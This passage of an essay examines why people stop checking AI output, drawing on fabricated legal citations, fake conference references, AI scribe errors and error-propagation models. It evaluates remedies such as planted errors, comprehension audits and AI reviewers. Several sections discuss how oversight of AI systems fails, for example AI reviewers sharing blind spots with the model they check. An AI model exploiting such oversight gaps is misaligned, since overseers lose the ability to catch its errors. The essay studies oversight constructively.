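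Readers found the error almost at once. A book podcaster posted a photograph of the page and a novelist shared it, according to Futurism. Xataka On's *The Chicago Sun-Times Published a Summer Reading List. There's Just One Problem* reports that the *Sun-Times* removed the list from its website and didn't charge subscribers for that day's premium edition. King Features dropped the writer. Someone who went looking for one of the books would have wasted a few minutes, but the error did more harm to the newspapers, because readers could reasonably wonder what else nobody had checked.

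View four fits this case better than tedium or the cost-benefit rule does. Each organisation could assume that the one before it had checked, and no writer's name was at risk because the list carried no byline, as The Public's Radio noted. Tedium is hard to blame because searching for 15 titles takes about ten minutes and doesn't involve writing the list again. According to view one, people are less likely to skip that kind of check. Skipping it isn't justified under the cost-benefit rule either, because ten minutes is very little for something that two large newspapers will print.

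*The Role of Human Creativity in the Presence of AI Creativity Tools* (Wang, Lua and colleagues, 2025) studied a student newsroom that used AI to turn articles into short videos. The students rewrote about half of the AI's script text but still accepted meaningless phrases and overly cheerful language. Two professional television journalists made similar mistakes. The newsroom, however, had an editor who expected to find problems and reviewed every video. The editor published only 16 of 26, although some of the others were still in progress when the study ended.

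### References in court filings and research papers

References are a dull part of important documents, but a lawyer can usually look up a case in a minute or two. If low stakes were the only reason people skip checks, fabricated references should be very rare in court filings.

Damien Charlotin, a legal researcher in Paris, maintains a public database of decisions in which a court found or suggested that someone had relied on material invented by AI. It contained more than 500 cases by the end of 2025. Many involved people representing themselves, who have plenty at stake but may not know how to check a citation or have access to a legal database, so their cases are poor evidence about whether tedium stops people from checking. Lawyers' cases are more useful because looking up citations is part of their job.

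In *Lacey v. State Farm*, an insurance dispute in California, a lawyer used AI tools to outline a brief and sent the outline to colleagues at a second law firm, who put the material into the brief without knowing where it came from. Nobody at either firm checked the citations. About nine of the 27 were wrong, and at least two of the cases didn't exist. The retired judge overseeing the dispute over evidence found the brief persuasive, looked up the cases to learn more, and discovered the problem. When he asked about two of them, the lawyers sent a revised brief that contained other AI errors. In May 2025, he ordered the firms to pay about $31,000.

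The lawyers in the second firm had no special reason to be suspicious, just as the *Sun-Times* didn't know its supplement was partly AI-written. The revised brief is harder to excuse because by then the lawyers knew something was wrong, were answering to a judge and had only a few pages to check. Tedium could explain why they still didn't check every citation, but so could haste or a belief that the two errors were isolated.

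In another case, false citations got past the judge as well. A Georgia trial court issued an order in a divorce case that relied on two cases that didn't exist. A lawyer for one side had prepared the order, as often happens there. The other party had to appeal to get it thrown out. The state's Court of Appeals noticed the false citations, threw out the order in June 2025 and fined the lawyer $2,500.

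Research papers show how common the problem is across a complete set of documents, including those nobody had complained about. In January 2026, GPTZero, which sells AI-detection software, said it had scanned the 4,841 papers accepted by NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, and confirmed 100 invented references in 51 of them. That is about 1% of papers, or about one reference in 2,400 if the average paper has 50. GPTZero has a commercial interest in finding such errors, but anyone can check whether a cited paper exists. Several expert reviewers had read each paper before the conference accepted it, but they were judging the research and had little reason to look up every reference.

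The low rate doesn't show that most authors checked their references. Many may not have used AI to write them, and AI tools have become more accurate. *Fabrication and errors in the bibliographic citations generated by ChatGPT* (Walters and Wilder, 2023) found that 55% of GPT-3.5's references were fabricated, compared with 18% of GPT-4's. An author who checked nothing would therefore have submitted far fewer fake references with the newer model.

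The damage from a false reference also varies. One that supports an uncontroversial background sentence in a paper wastes the time of anyone who looks for it but doesn't affect the paper's results. In a legal brief, a citation is part of the argument. Although the task is equally dull in both places, the rule in view three would justify more checking in the brief, and it is hard to see how it could justify checking none of the citations there.

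### "Vegetative electron microscopy"

In an April 2025 article for The Conversation, Aaron Snoswell and two colleagues at Queensland University of Technology traced the phrase "vegetative electron microscopy", which is not a real scientific technique. One source was an error in digitising papers from the 1950s. The software that converted the pages to text joined "vegetative" in one column to "electron microscopy" in the next.

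Translation was probably another source of the phrase "vegetative electron microscopy." In Persian, the words for "vegetative" and "scanning" differ by a single dot, and scanning electron microscopy is a common technique. The phrase appeared in English in Iranian papers in 2017 and 2019. By the time of the article, Google Scholar listed 22 papers containing it.

Authors, reviewers and editors could all have caught the phrase, but the name of a standard technique is easy to skim. Readers eventually spotted it and reported it online. One publisher retracted a paper, and another, Elsevier, first defended the wording and later issued a correction.

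Snoswell and colleagues then gave language models passages from the original papers to complete. Two older models, GPT-2 and BERT, didn't produce the phrase, but GPT-3 often did, and the error persisted in later models such as GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The researchers suspected the phrase came from Common Crawl, a huge collection of web pages that developers use for training, but they couldn't confirm it because companies don't publish their training data.

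The phrase doesn't seem to have harmed anyone, and it has even helped readers spot papers that their authors may not have read carefully. But it lasted for decades, and correcting the papers doesn't remove it from a model already trained on them.

### Four ways a small error grows

The simplest way for a small error to spread is by copying. Sorin and Klang (2026) point out in *AI Scribe Safety* that a signed medical note may supply text for the next note, a referral letter or a billing code. A wrong dose can therefore pass from one medication list to another. AI tools can also copy errors that people made. In *Propagation of Interpreter Errors by Ambient AI Scribes*, two scribes carried 55% and 60% of an interpreter's 20 errors into the clinical note. For errors in interpreting what the patient had said, the figures were 80% and 100%. A doctor who doesn't speak the patient's language has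 little chance of noticing these errors.

Whether a copied error dies out depends on how often people reuse the document and how often they catch the mistake. Suppose each faulty document supplies text for r later ones, and whoever reuses it catches the error with probability d. Each faulty document then leads to r(1 − d) more on average. If that number is below one, the expected total, including the original, is

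1 / [1 − r(1 − d)]

| Later documents that reuse each one | Catch rate of a third | Catch rate of a half | Catch rate of 80% |
|---|---|---|---|
| **1** | 3 | 2 | 1.3 |
| **1.4** | 15 | 3.3 | 1.4 |
| **1.8** | No limit | 10 | 1.6 |

The catch rate in Biro and colleagues' simulation was roughly a third. At that rate, raising reuse from 1 to 1.4 multiplies the expected damage by five, but at a catch rate of 80% it makes almost no difference. In the model, every reader is equally likely to notice the error. In practice, later readers are further from the original conversation and may find it harder to tell that anything is wrong.

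An error does more damage when someone uses it as evidence. The invented cases in the Georgia order mattered because a court based a decision on them. Medical notes carry the same risk. Sorin and Klang give the example of a note that leaves out a patient's breathlessness, so the next clinician doesn't know anyone discussed it. The omission may seem minor in a record of the first visit, but it is serious if the second clinician is trying to explain chest pain. The person who signed the note couldn't easily have predicted the harm, because it depended on what the next clinician would need to know.

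When one tool makes the same mistake for thousands of users, they face the same problem as the 50 readers of a meeting summary, even if nobody passes a document on. Suppose a fault in an AI scribe wastes two minutes a year for each of 30,000 clinicians. Together they lose 1,000 hours, but no individual would spend an hour investigating it. The developer is much better placed to find the fault, provided enough users notice and report it.

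Errors can also enter the data used to train new models. According to *How to Reduce Whisper Hallucination* (2026), developers trained Distil-Whisper and Kotoba-Whisper on Whisper's transcripts, so Whisper's faults can spread to those models. Koenecke and colleagues also cite reporting that OpenAI used Whisper to transcribe more than a million hours of YouTube videos to train GPT-4. Nobody has shown that Whisper's inventions made GPT-4 worse. A single false sentence probably has almost no effect on a large model, but a mistake that recurs in the same form gives the model a pattern to learn. Whisper repeatedly adds stock phrases such as "thanks for watching", so these are more likely to carry over than a one-off invention.

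These routes can combine. Copying put "vegetative electron microscopy" into enough documents for models to learn it, and the models can now supply it to new authors. That is probably unusual, and most wrong dates in meeting minutes won't spread. People reuse medical notes, legal authorities and published papers much more than they reuse minutes, so the tedium of checking a document is a poor guide to how far its errors will spread.

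### The errors nobody finds

We know about most of the real-world errors above because someone found them, so the sample is biased in two directions.

Famous cases exaggerate the danger of unchecked text because the news rarely covers summaries with harmless mistakes, or the thousands of unread summaries with none. If 500 court cases involve invented citations, the risk in a typical filing could be high or tiny, depending on how many filings used AI. The doctors who found serious errors in 5.3% of their drafts were rating what could happen if nobody corrected them, so the figure is weak evidence of how many patients were harmed.

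But case counts also miss errors that nobody is in a position to notice. Opposing lawyers look for false citations, and anyone with a search engine could expose the reading list. Nothing in a medical note shows what was left out, and the patient may never see the note. Suppose 100 invented citations and 100 false statements in internal reports go out unchecked. If opponents and judges expose half of the citations while colleagues expose one in 50 of the false statements, the public record will contain 50 legal cases and two office ones. Lawyers would look far more careless than office workers, although both let through the same number of errors.

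For that reason, incidents can't settle whether people check tedious, minor work less than other work. They are good evidence that a routine error can spread far, but a poor guide to how often that happens. Estimating the frequency would require following a random sample of documents, including those nobody complained about. Sorin and Klang propose this for medical notes: researchers would trace errors from the consultation through the draft and signed note to later referrals, orders and summaries, recording whether anyone corrected them and whether they affected the patient's care. A similar study of meeting minutes would be cheaper and might well find that errors had almost no effect.

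## Which remedies restore checking

The four views of why people stop checking should imply different remedies. Breaks should help people whose attention has drifted, but not people who never opened the file. A compulsory step should help those who are avoiding the work, and better information about the stakes should help those who are weighing whether checking is worth the effort. A remedy that works is therefore some evidence about the cause, though most remedies could work for more than one reason.

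Researchers have tested few of these remedies on tedious, low-stakes AI output. "Partly" in the table means the output was routine or low-stakes, but nobody measured how tedious participants found it.

| Remedy | Where the main evidence comes from | Dull, minor AI output? |
|---|---|---|
| **Breaks and shorter sessions** | Airport X-ray images | No |
| **Planted errors** | Airport X-ray images, security video | No |
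| **Experiencing failures in training** | Simulated process control | No |
| **Questions before accepting** | AI-written drafts, including meeting minutes | Partly |
| **Critical comments beside the output** | AI-assisted shortlists of charities and films | Partly |
| **Accountability and rewards for catches** | AI-written posts and reports, extracted figures | Partly |
| **Random sampling** | Borrowed from quality control | No |
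| **Comprehension audits** | No trial yet | No |

Accountability and rewards are view four's own remedies, and their results were mixed in the experiments described earlier.

### Breaks and shorter sessions

Airport screeners search X-ray images of cabin bags for weapons and explosives. After at most 20 minutes, EU rules require them to take a ten-minute break or move to another job at the checkpoint. Buser (2023), in *Measuring and Maintaining Performance in X-ray Baggage Inspection at Security Checkpoints*, suggests that the limit probably comes from laboratory research on vigilance, not from studies of baggage screening.

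Buser and her co-authors tested the limit in a laboratory and at an airport. In the laboratory, one group of screeners took a ten-minute break every 20 minutes, while another worked for an hour without one. Neither group's performance declined, and the breaks made no difference. In the four-month airport study, screeners worked for up to 60 minutes in a room away from the checkpoint. Their hit rate fell during a session only when they had to examine many images per minute. Buser concludes that airports could consider sessions of 30 to 40 minutes.

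CASRA (2018), a Swiss centre for security research, describes similar airport data. When the workload was high, the hit rate dropped by 2% after ten minutes and then fell faster and faster.

The simplest version of view two does not easily explain these results, because an hour of X-ray images is monotonous at any pace. Workload seems to matter more, as view four predicts, although vigilance researchers have also found that faster tasks can produce a steeper decline. Shorter sessions are therefore most likely to help people who are rushing through a long queue.

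### Planted errors

Many airports insert pictures of fictional threats into about 1–4% of X-ray images. The software records whether the screener spots each one, which gives the airport a catch rate. The pictures are also meant to improve that rate by showing screeners threats more often and keeping them motivated.

There is fairly good evidence that planted threats measure detection. Buser compared screeners' results with covert tests, in which people try to smuggle real threat items through the checkpoint, and concluded that planted images can be a valid measure of how well screeners find real threats. But scoring one screener reliably took about 100 planted images, or 5,000 images in total if 2% contain a planted threat. At that rate, a manager who reads one AI summary a week would need almost a century to be scored. An office could more easily estimate a whole team's catch rate, since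 100 planted errors spread across everyone would give a margin of error of about ten percentage points.

It is less clear that planting errors makes people better at checking. In theory it should. Suppose one AI-written product description in 50 has an error, and the employer plants errors in another one in 50. The formula for the best threshold in view two then implies that a checker should want only about half as much evidence before objecting, provided that missing a planted error matters to them as much as missing a real one. *CCTV* tested the idea on 73 people who watched for significant events in a 90-minute video from an industrial plant. For two of the three groups, the researchers had electronically inserted objects into the video. There were signs that the objects improved alertness, but the effect was not statistically significant.

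Planted errors also need to look real. *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2022) found that about a third of the threat images planted in baggage X-rays looked unrealistic, so some screeners may be learning to spot fakes. Reviewers of AI text could do the same if, for example, planted dates were always absurd but real mistakes were only a day off.

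*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) proposes planting known errors in the output of AI agents. If the person overseeing an agent missed one, their employer would take it as evidence of failing judgement and could respond with a break, different work or retraining. An advantage of this method is that it doesn't rely on people to notice their own lapses.

The proposal comes from a position paper that tests no remedy. Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge that this kind of monitoring is workplace surveillance and that employers could reuse the results in performance reviews. Planted errors are also harder to contain in documents than in airport screening, where a fictional gun disappears when the next bag comes up. A wrong delivery date planted in a summary will reach all 50 readers unless the software removes it first.

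Even if planted errors worked, this wouldn't show that attention was the cause, because they also make people answerable for what they miss, which is view four's remedy. An experiment could separate the two effects by promising half of the checkers that nobody would see their individual scores.

### Experiencing failures

People might also check more if they have seen the system fail. Bahner, Hüper and Manzey (2008) had 24 people run a simulated process control system with an automated aid that diagnosed faults and recommended what to do. Those who experienced rare failures of the aid during training later looked up more of the information needed to verify its advice than the others did. The researchers caution that such training may not fully remove complacency.

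In a related experiment, also with 24 participants, Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey (*Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control*) trained some people with an aid that missed faults and only told the others that it might fail. Those who experienced the misses became less complacent about the alarms and overlooked fewer faults when the aid gave no alarm. But they were no less complacent about its diagnoses and followed wrong ones just as often.

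The standard notice that a chatbot can make mistakes resembles the weaker training in this experiment. Showing the project manager a summary that left out an important decision might do more, but these results suggest it would probably teach the manager to look for omissions and do little to help them catch wrong dates. The benefit may be short-lived, since programmers in the study by Dissanayake and colleagues seemed to relax after a single correct output.

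Failure training probably works by changing what people expect from the system, not by making them less tired. If it got people to check AI output again, that would support views three and four at least as much as view two.

### Giving the check to someone else

If people skip a check because they wanted to be rid of the task, the obvious remedy is to give the check to someone who was never assigned the task. Mitchell and colleagues recommend separating the roles for a slightly different reason: people who benefit from an output have an incentive to approve it.

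A colleague who didn't delegate the minutes has no need to avoid them, but may find them just as dull and know less about what the meeting decided. The annotators in Beck and colleagues' experiment hadn't delegated anything either, yet they missed most of the errors that could be spotted only by understanding the rules. Adding a second reader doesn't guarantee better checking, since automation bias can affect teams as well as individuals, according to *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*.

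An office could test the remedy with little effort by having pairs of managers swap summaries for a month and planting errors in both the swapped and unswapped ones. If managers caught more errors in summaries they hadn't delegated, despite knowing less about the meetings, avoidance would be a plausible explanation.

### Making people think before they accept

Some software makes people answer a question before they can accept an AI's output, which designers call a cognitive forcing function. Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) tested two such questions on 214 people who reviewed AI-written drafts and the step-by-step plans behind them. The drafts were a library notice, an analysis of product reviews, a persuasive essay, tidied-up city-council minutes and a news summary. The researchers planted errors in the plans for the analysis, the minutes and the news summary, and each error carried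 over into the draft.

One group had to choose a step in the plan and say what the AI had assumed. Another had to pick the most critical step and consider what would happen if it failed or changed. A third group answered both questions, and a control group just clicked "Proceed".

People who answered the question about assumptions accepted faulty drafts least often, and those who answered the what-if question accepted them most often. This was the only significant difference between groups. Ghosh and colleagues conclude that the assumptions question reduced overreliance, but no group differed significantly from the people who just clicked "Proceed".

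A second analysis, which adjusted for differences between people and tasks, contradicts the raw results. The assumptions group was the most accurate in the raw results, but the adjusted figures give it less than half the control group's odds of judging a draft correctly. They also reverse the order of all four groups and make faulty drafts look easier to judge than sound ones, when the raw results showed the opposite. One possible explanation is that wrong judgements were accidentally counted as right. If so, the assumptions question more than halved the odds of a wrong judgement. If the analysis is correct as published, the question made people's judgements less accurate.

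Interviews with 12 other people suggest that the questions at least got participants who had skipped the plan to go back to it. Many also returned to source material they had barely read. One would hope for this effect from a compulsory step. But Ghosh and colleagues had assigned the tasks and offered a bonus for good feedback, so participants weren't trying to avoid work they had chosen to hand over.

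The burden on users was modest. Overall mental load didn't differ significantly between the groups in the main experiment. In the interviews, one person found the assumptions question "more annoying than helpful", and another said the what-if question "interrupted my thought process". Users' preferences were a poor guide to what worked. People in the main experiment rated answering both questions as the most helpful, but doing so didn't significantly improve their judgements.

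Critical comments beside the output require less of people, who can ignore them. Drosos, Sarkar and colleagues (2025), in *It makes you think*, gave 24 people an AI tool for shortlisting either charities applying for grants or films for a family evening. The tool suggested criteria for ranking the options, and half the participants also saw a short critique of each criterion, such as a warning that a more detailed proposal doesn't guarantee success.

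The critiques prompted some people to think of new criteria or question what the data could show. But they had no significant effect on how much the shortlists varied or on overall scores for reflection and trust. People with critiques performed 155 actions in the tool, compared with 152 for people without.

The critiques may even have made people less wary. When asked whether they had considered that the AI could be wrong, people who saw the critiques gave an average rating of 3.1 out of 5, against 4.1 for the others. Perhaps they felt that the critiques made their own doubt unnecessary. The result could also be due to chance, since Drosos and colleagues compared answers to dozens of questions from only 24 people.

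Participants' comments suggest that checking of minor work will be hard to restore. One said they might do a "very low stakes task", such as choosing films, without much thought. Another expected critiques to put people off during "a quick and dirty job", and a third was used to ignoring warning text. Under view three, people should be selective in roughly this way, but it means that optional prompts will tend to fail on the work people already check least.

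### Information about stakes and random samples

If people skip checks because they think little is at stake, telling them when more is at stake should help. An AI notetaker could show how many people will receive a summary, or highlight a deadline that has changed since last week. But such information may not be enough, since a warning about the consequences didn't prevent neglect in Le and Kunz's clinic experiment.

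For work that really is minor, view three suggests checking a random sample. If a share p of a large batch is wrong and someone checks n items perfectly, the chance of finding at least one error is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If 2% of items are wrong, checking 100 gives an 87% chance of finding at least one error, assuming the reviewer catches every error they see. If the reviewer catches only 70% of errors, the share of items they would identify as wrong falls from 2% to 1.4%, and the chance of finding at least one falls to 76%. If a bored reviewer catches only 20%, the chance is 33%.

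Checking a random sample still lets most errors through. Suppose ten of an office's 500 summaries are wrong. Checking 100 of them at a 70% catch rate will correct 1.4 errors on average and leave 8.6. The main benefit is that the office can estimate its error rate. If the 100 checks find nothing, it can be fairly confident that no more than about 4% of its summaries are wrong.

Sampling becomes less useful as AI improves. If one item in 1,000 is wrong, a reviewer who catches every error they see would have to check about 2,000 items to have an 87% chance of finding one.

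Sampling could also help test why people skip checks. Each sampled summary represents several others, so checking it carefully is worth more, and there are fewer to check. If people skip checks because they think checking every summary isn't worth the effort, they should be willing to check the sample properly. If they simply can't face the work, they will neglect the sample too.

### Comprehension audits

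An employer can also sample people's understanding of AI output instead of the output itself. Bodkin and colleagues propose comprehension audits for companies that use AI to develop more advanced AI. An audit would work as follows:

1. Independent auditors choose a piece of work, either at random or because something suggests that nobody reviewed it properly. They study it without telling the people responsible.
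2. The auditors then call those people to a meeting at short notice, so that there is little time to cram. The meeting resembles an oral exam and might last up to 90 minutes.
3. The staff explain what the work does, why they designed it that way and how it can fail. They can use AI to find and display material, but not to produce answers. At least one of them must understand each important part.
4. The auditors give a pass, a conditional pass or a failure, based on what people understood when they approved the work. Staff can appeal.
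5. After a failure, the company pauses the release of anything that depends on the work until someone has fixed the gap in understanding. Repeated failures can cost a team its authority to release anything.

By the same sampling formula, 17 random audits have a 99% chance of finding at least one failure if a quarter of the work would fail. If only 5% would fail, it takes 90 audits to have the same chance.

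Bodkin and colleagues want the audits to be blameless, with no individual disciplined, so that people have less reason to hide what they don't know. The threat of a paused release still gives the whole team a reason to read what it approves, so the audits address view four as well as view three.

Nobody has piloted the audits, and they test whether people can explain their work, which is slightly different from whether they checked it. An engineer could explain a design perfectly and still have missed a swapped digit. Audits would also take far too much time to use on meeting minutes. A quicker equivalent would be for the boss to occasionally ask the manager what the summary said.

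### Making checks easier

If people skip checks to save effort, making checks easier may also help. Checking the work of AI agents can take a lot of effort. In *The Oversight Fallacy*, a July report for the research institute Data & Society, Passi and Singh (2026) describe five agents that worked together to find which two US presidents' birthplaces are farthest apart from west to east. The agents exchanged 90 messages, and their log ran to 7,230 words. Few people would read all of that to confirm the names of two cities.

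Yet checking only the answer can miss a serious mistake. Passi and Singh observed a biology laboratory that asked an agent to compare how fast fruit flies moved with a light on and off. The agent used one fly to represent them all, when it should have calculated an average for each fly and then averaged across the group. That fly happened to be close to the true average, so the result passed the laboratory's automatic test, and random checks of final answers would have missed the error too. The researchers found it only when they reviewed the agent's method.

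The report distinguishes three oversight practices, each with its own limits:

- **Auditing afterwards** can reveal a faulty method, but the records are long and scattered, and the damage may already be done.
- **Monitoring during the work** allows people to step in earlier, but they have to keep up with a fast-moving system. It is easier with a few well-chosen cues. One researcher plotted the movements of a fly's left and right front legs, which should alternate when it walks. If they don't, something is wrong with the analysis. The plot takes seconds to read, though it wouldn't reveal labels that were out by a single video frame.
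- **Steering beforehand** means setting limits and giving instructions before the agent starts. It prevents some mistakes, but a user who has to spell out every detail saves little by delegating.

Passi and Singh recommend that developers let users click on part of an output to see the steps behind it. In a meeting summary, clicking on a delivery date could bring up the moment in the recording when someone mentioned it. That might cut a five-minute check to a few seconds, making the check worthwhile even for one reader. They also argue that employers should give the people responsible for oversight enough time, training and authority to stop an agent or make it redo the work. These recommendations come from fieldwork, and the report doesn't measure whether they help people catch more errors.

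### AI reviewers

Another AI system could do the checking. It doesn't get bored, and it can compare every line of an expense report with the receipts at little cost. Mitchell and colleagues recommend automatic checks for things that don't require judgement, which would cover much of the dullest work. They also suggest "guardian agents" that alert people when their oversight shows signs of slipping.

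An AI reviewer may miss errors made by the AI that wrote the text, especially if both are built on the same model or rely on the same faulty source. If speech-recognition software invents a sentence and an AI repeats it in a summary, a reviewer that compares the summary with the transcript will find that they match. It would need the recording to discover the mistake.

AI review also gives people another reason not to check the output themselves. Bodkin and colleagues quote an OpenAI researcher who says that staff have "really no choice" but to ask one AI model to read another's output, and who thinks that people were still reading the code one or two generations of models ago. Bodkin and colleagues argue that AI review can't replace human understanding of AI systems until someone proves it adequate. That standard is reasonable for developing powerful AI but demanding for work like meeting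 minutes.

Whether an AI reviewer reduces errors depends on how people respond to it. Suppose a batch of AI output contains 100 errors and a person checking alone catches half, so 50 get through. An AI reviewer is then added, but it can't recognise 50 of the 100 errors because it shares the blind spots of the AI that produced the batch. It catches 80% of the other 50, which leaves 60 for the person to find. If the person still catches half, 30 get through. If they check less carefully and catch a tenth, 54 get through, four more than without the AI reviewer.
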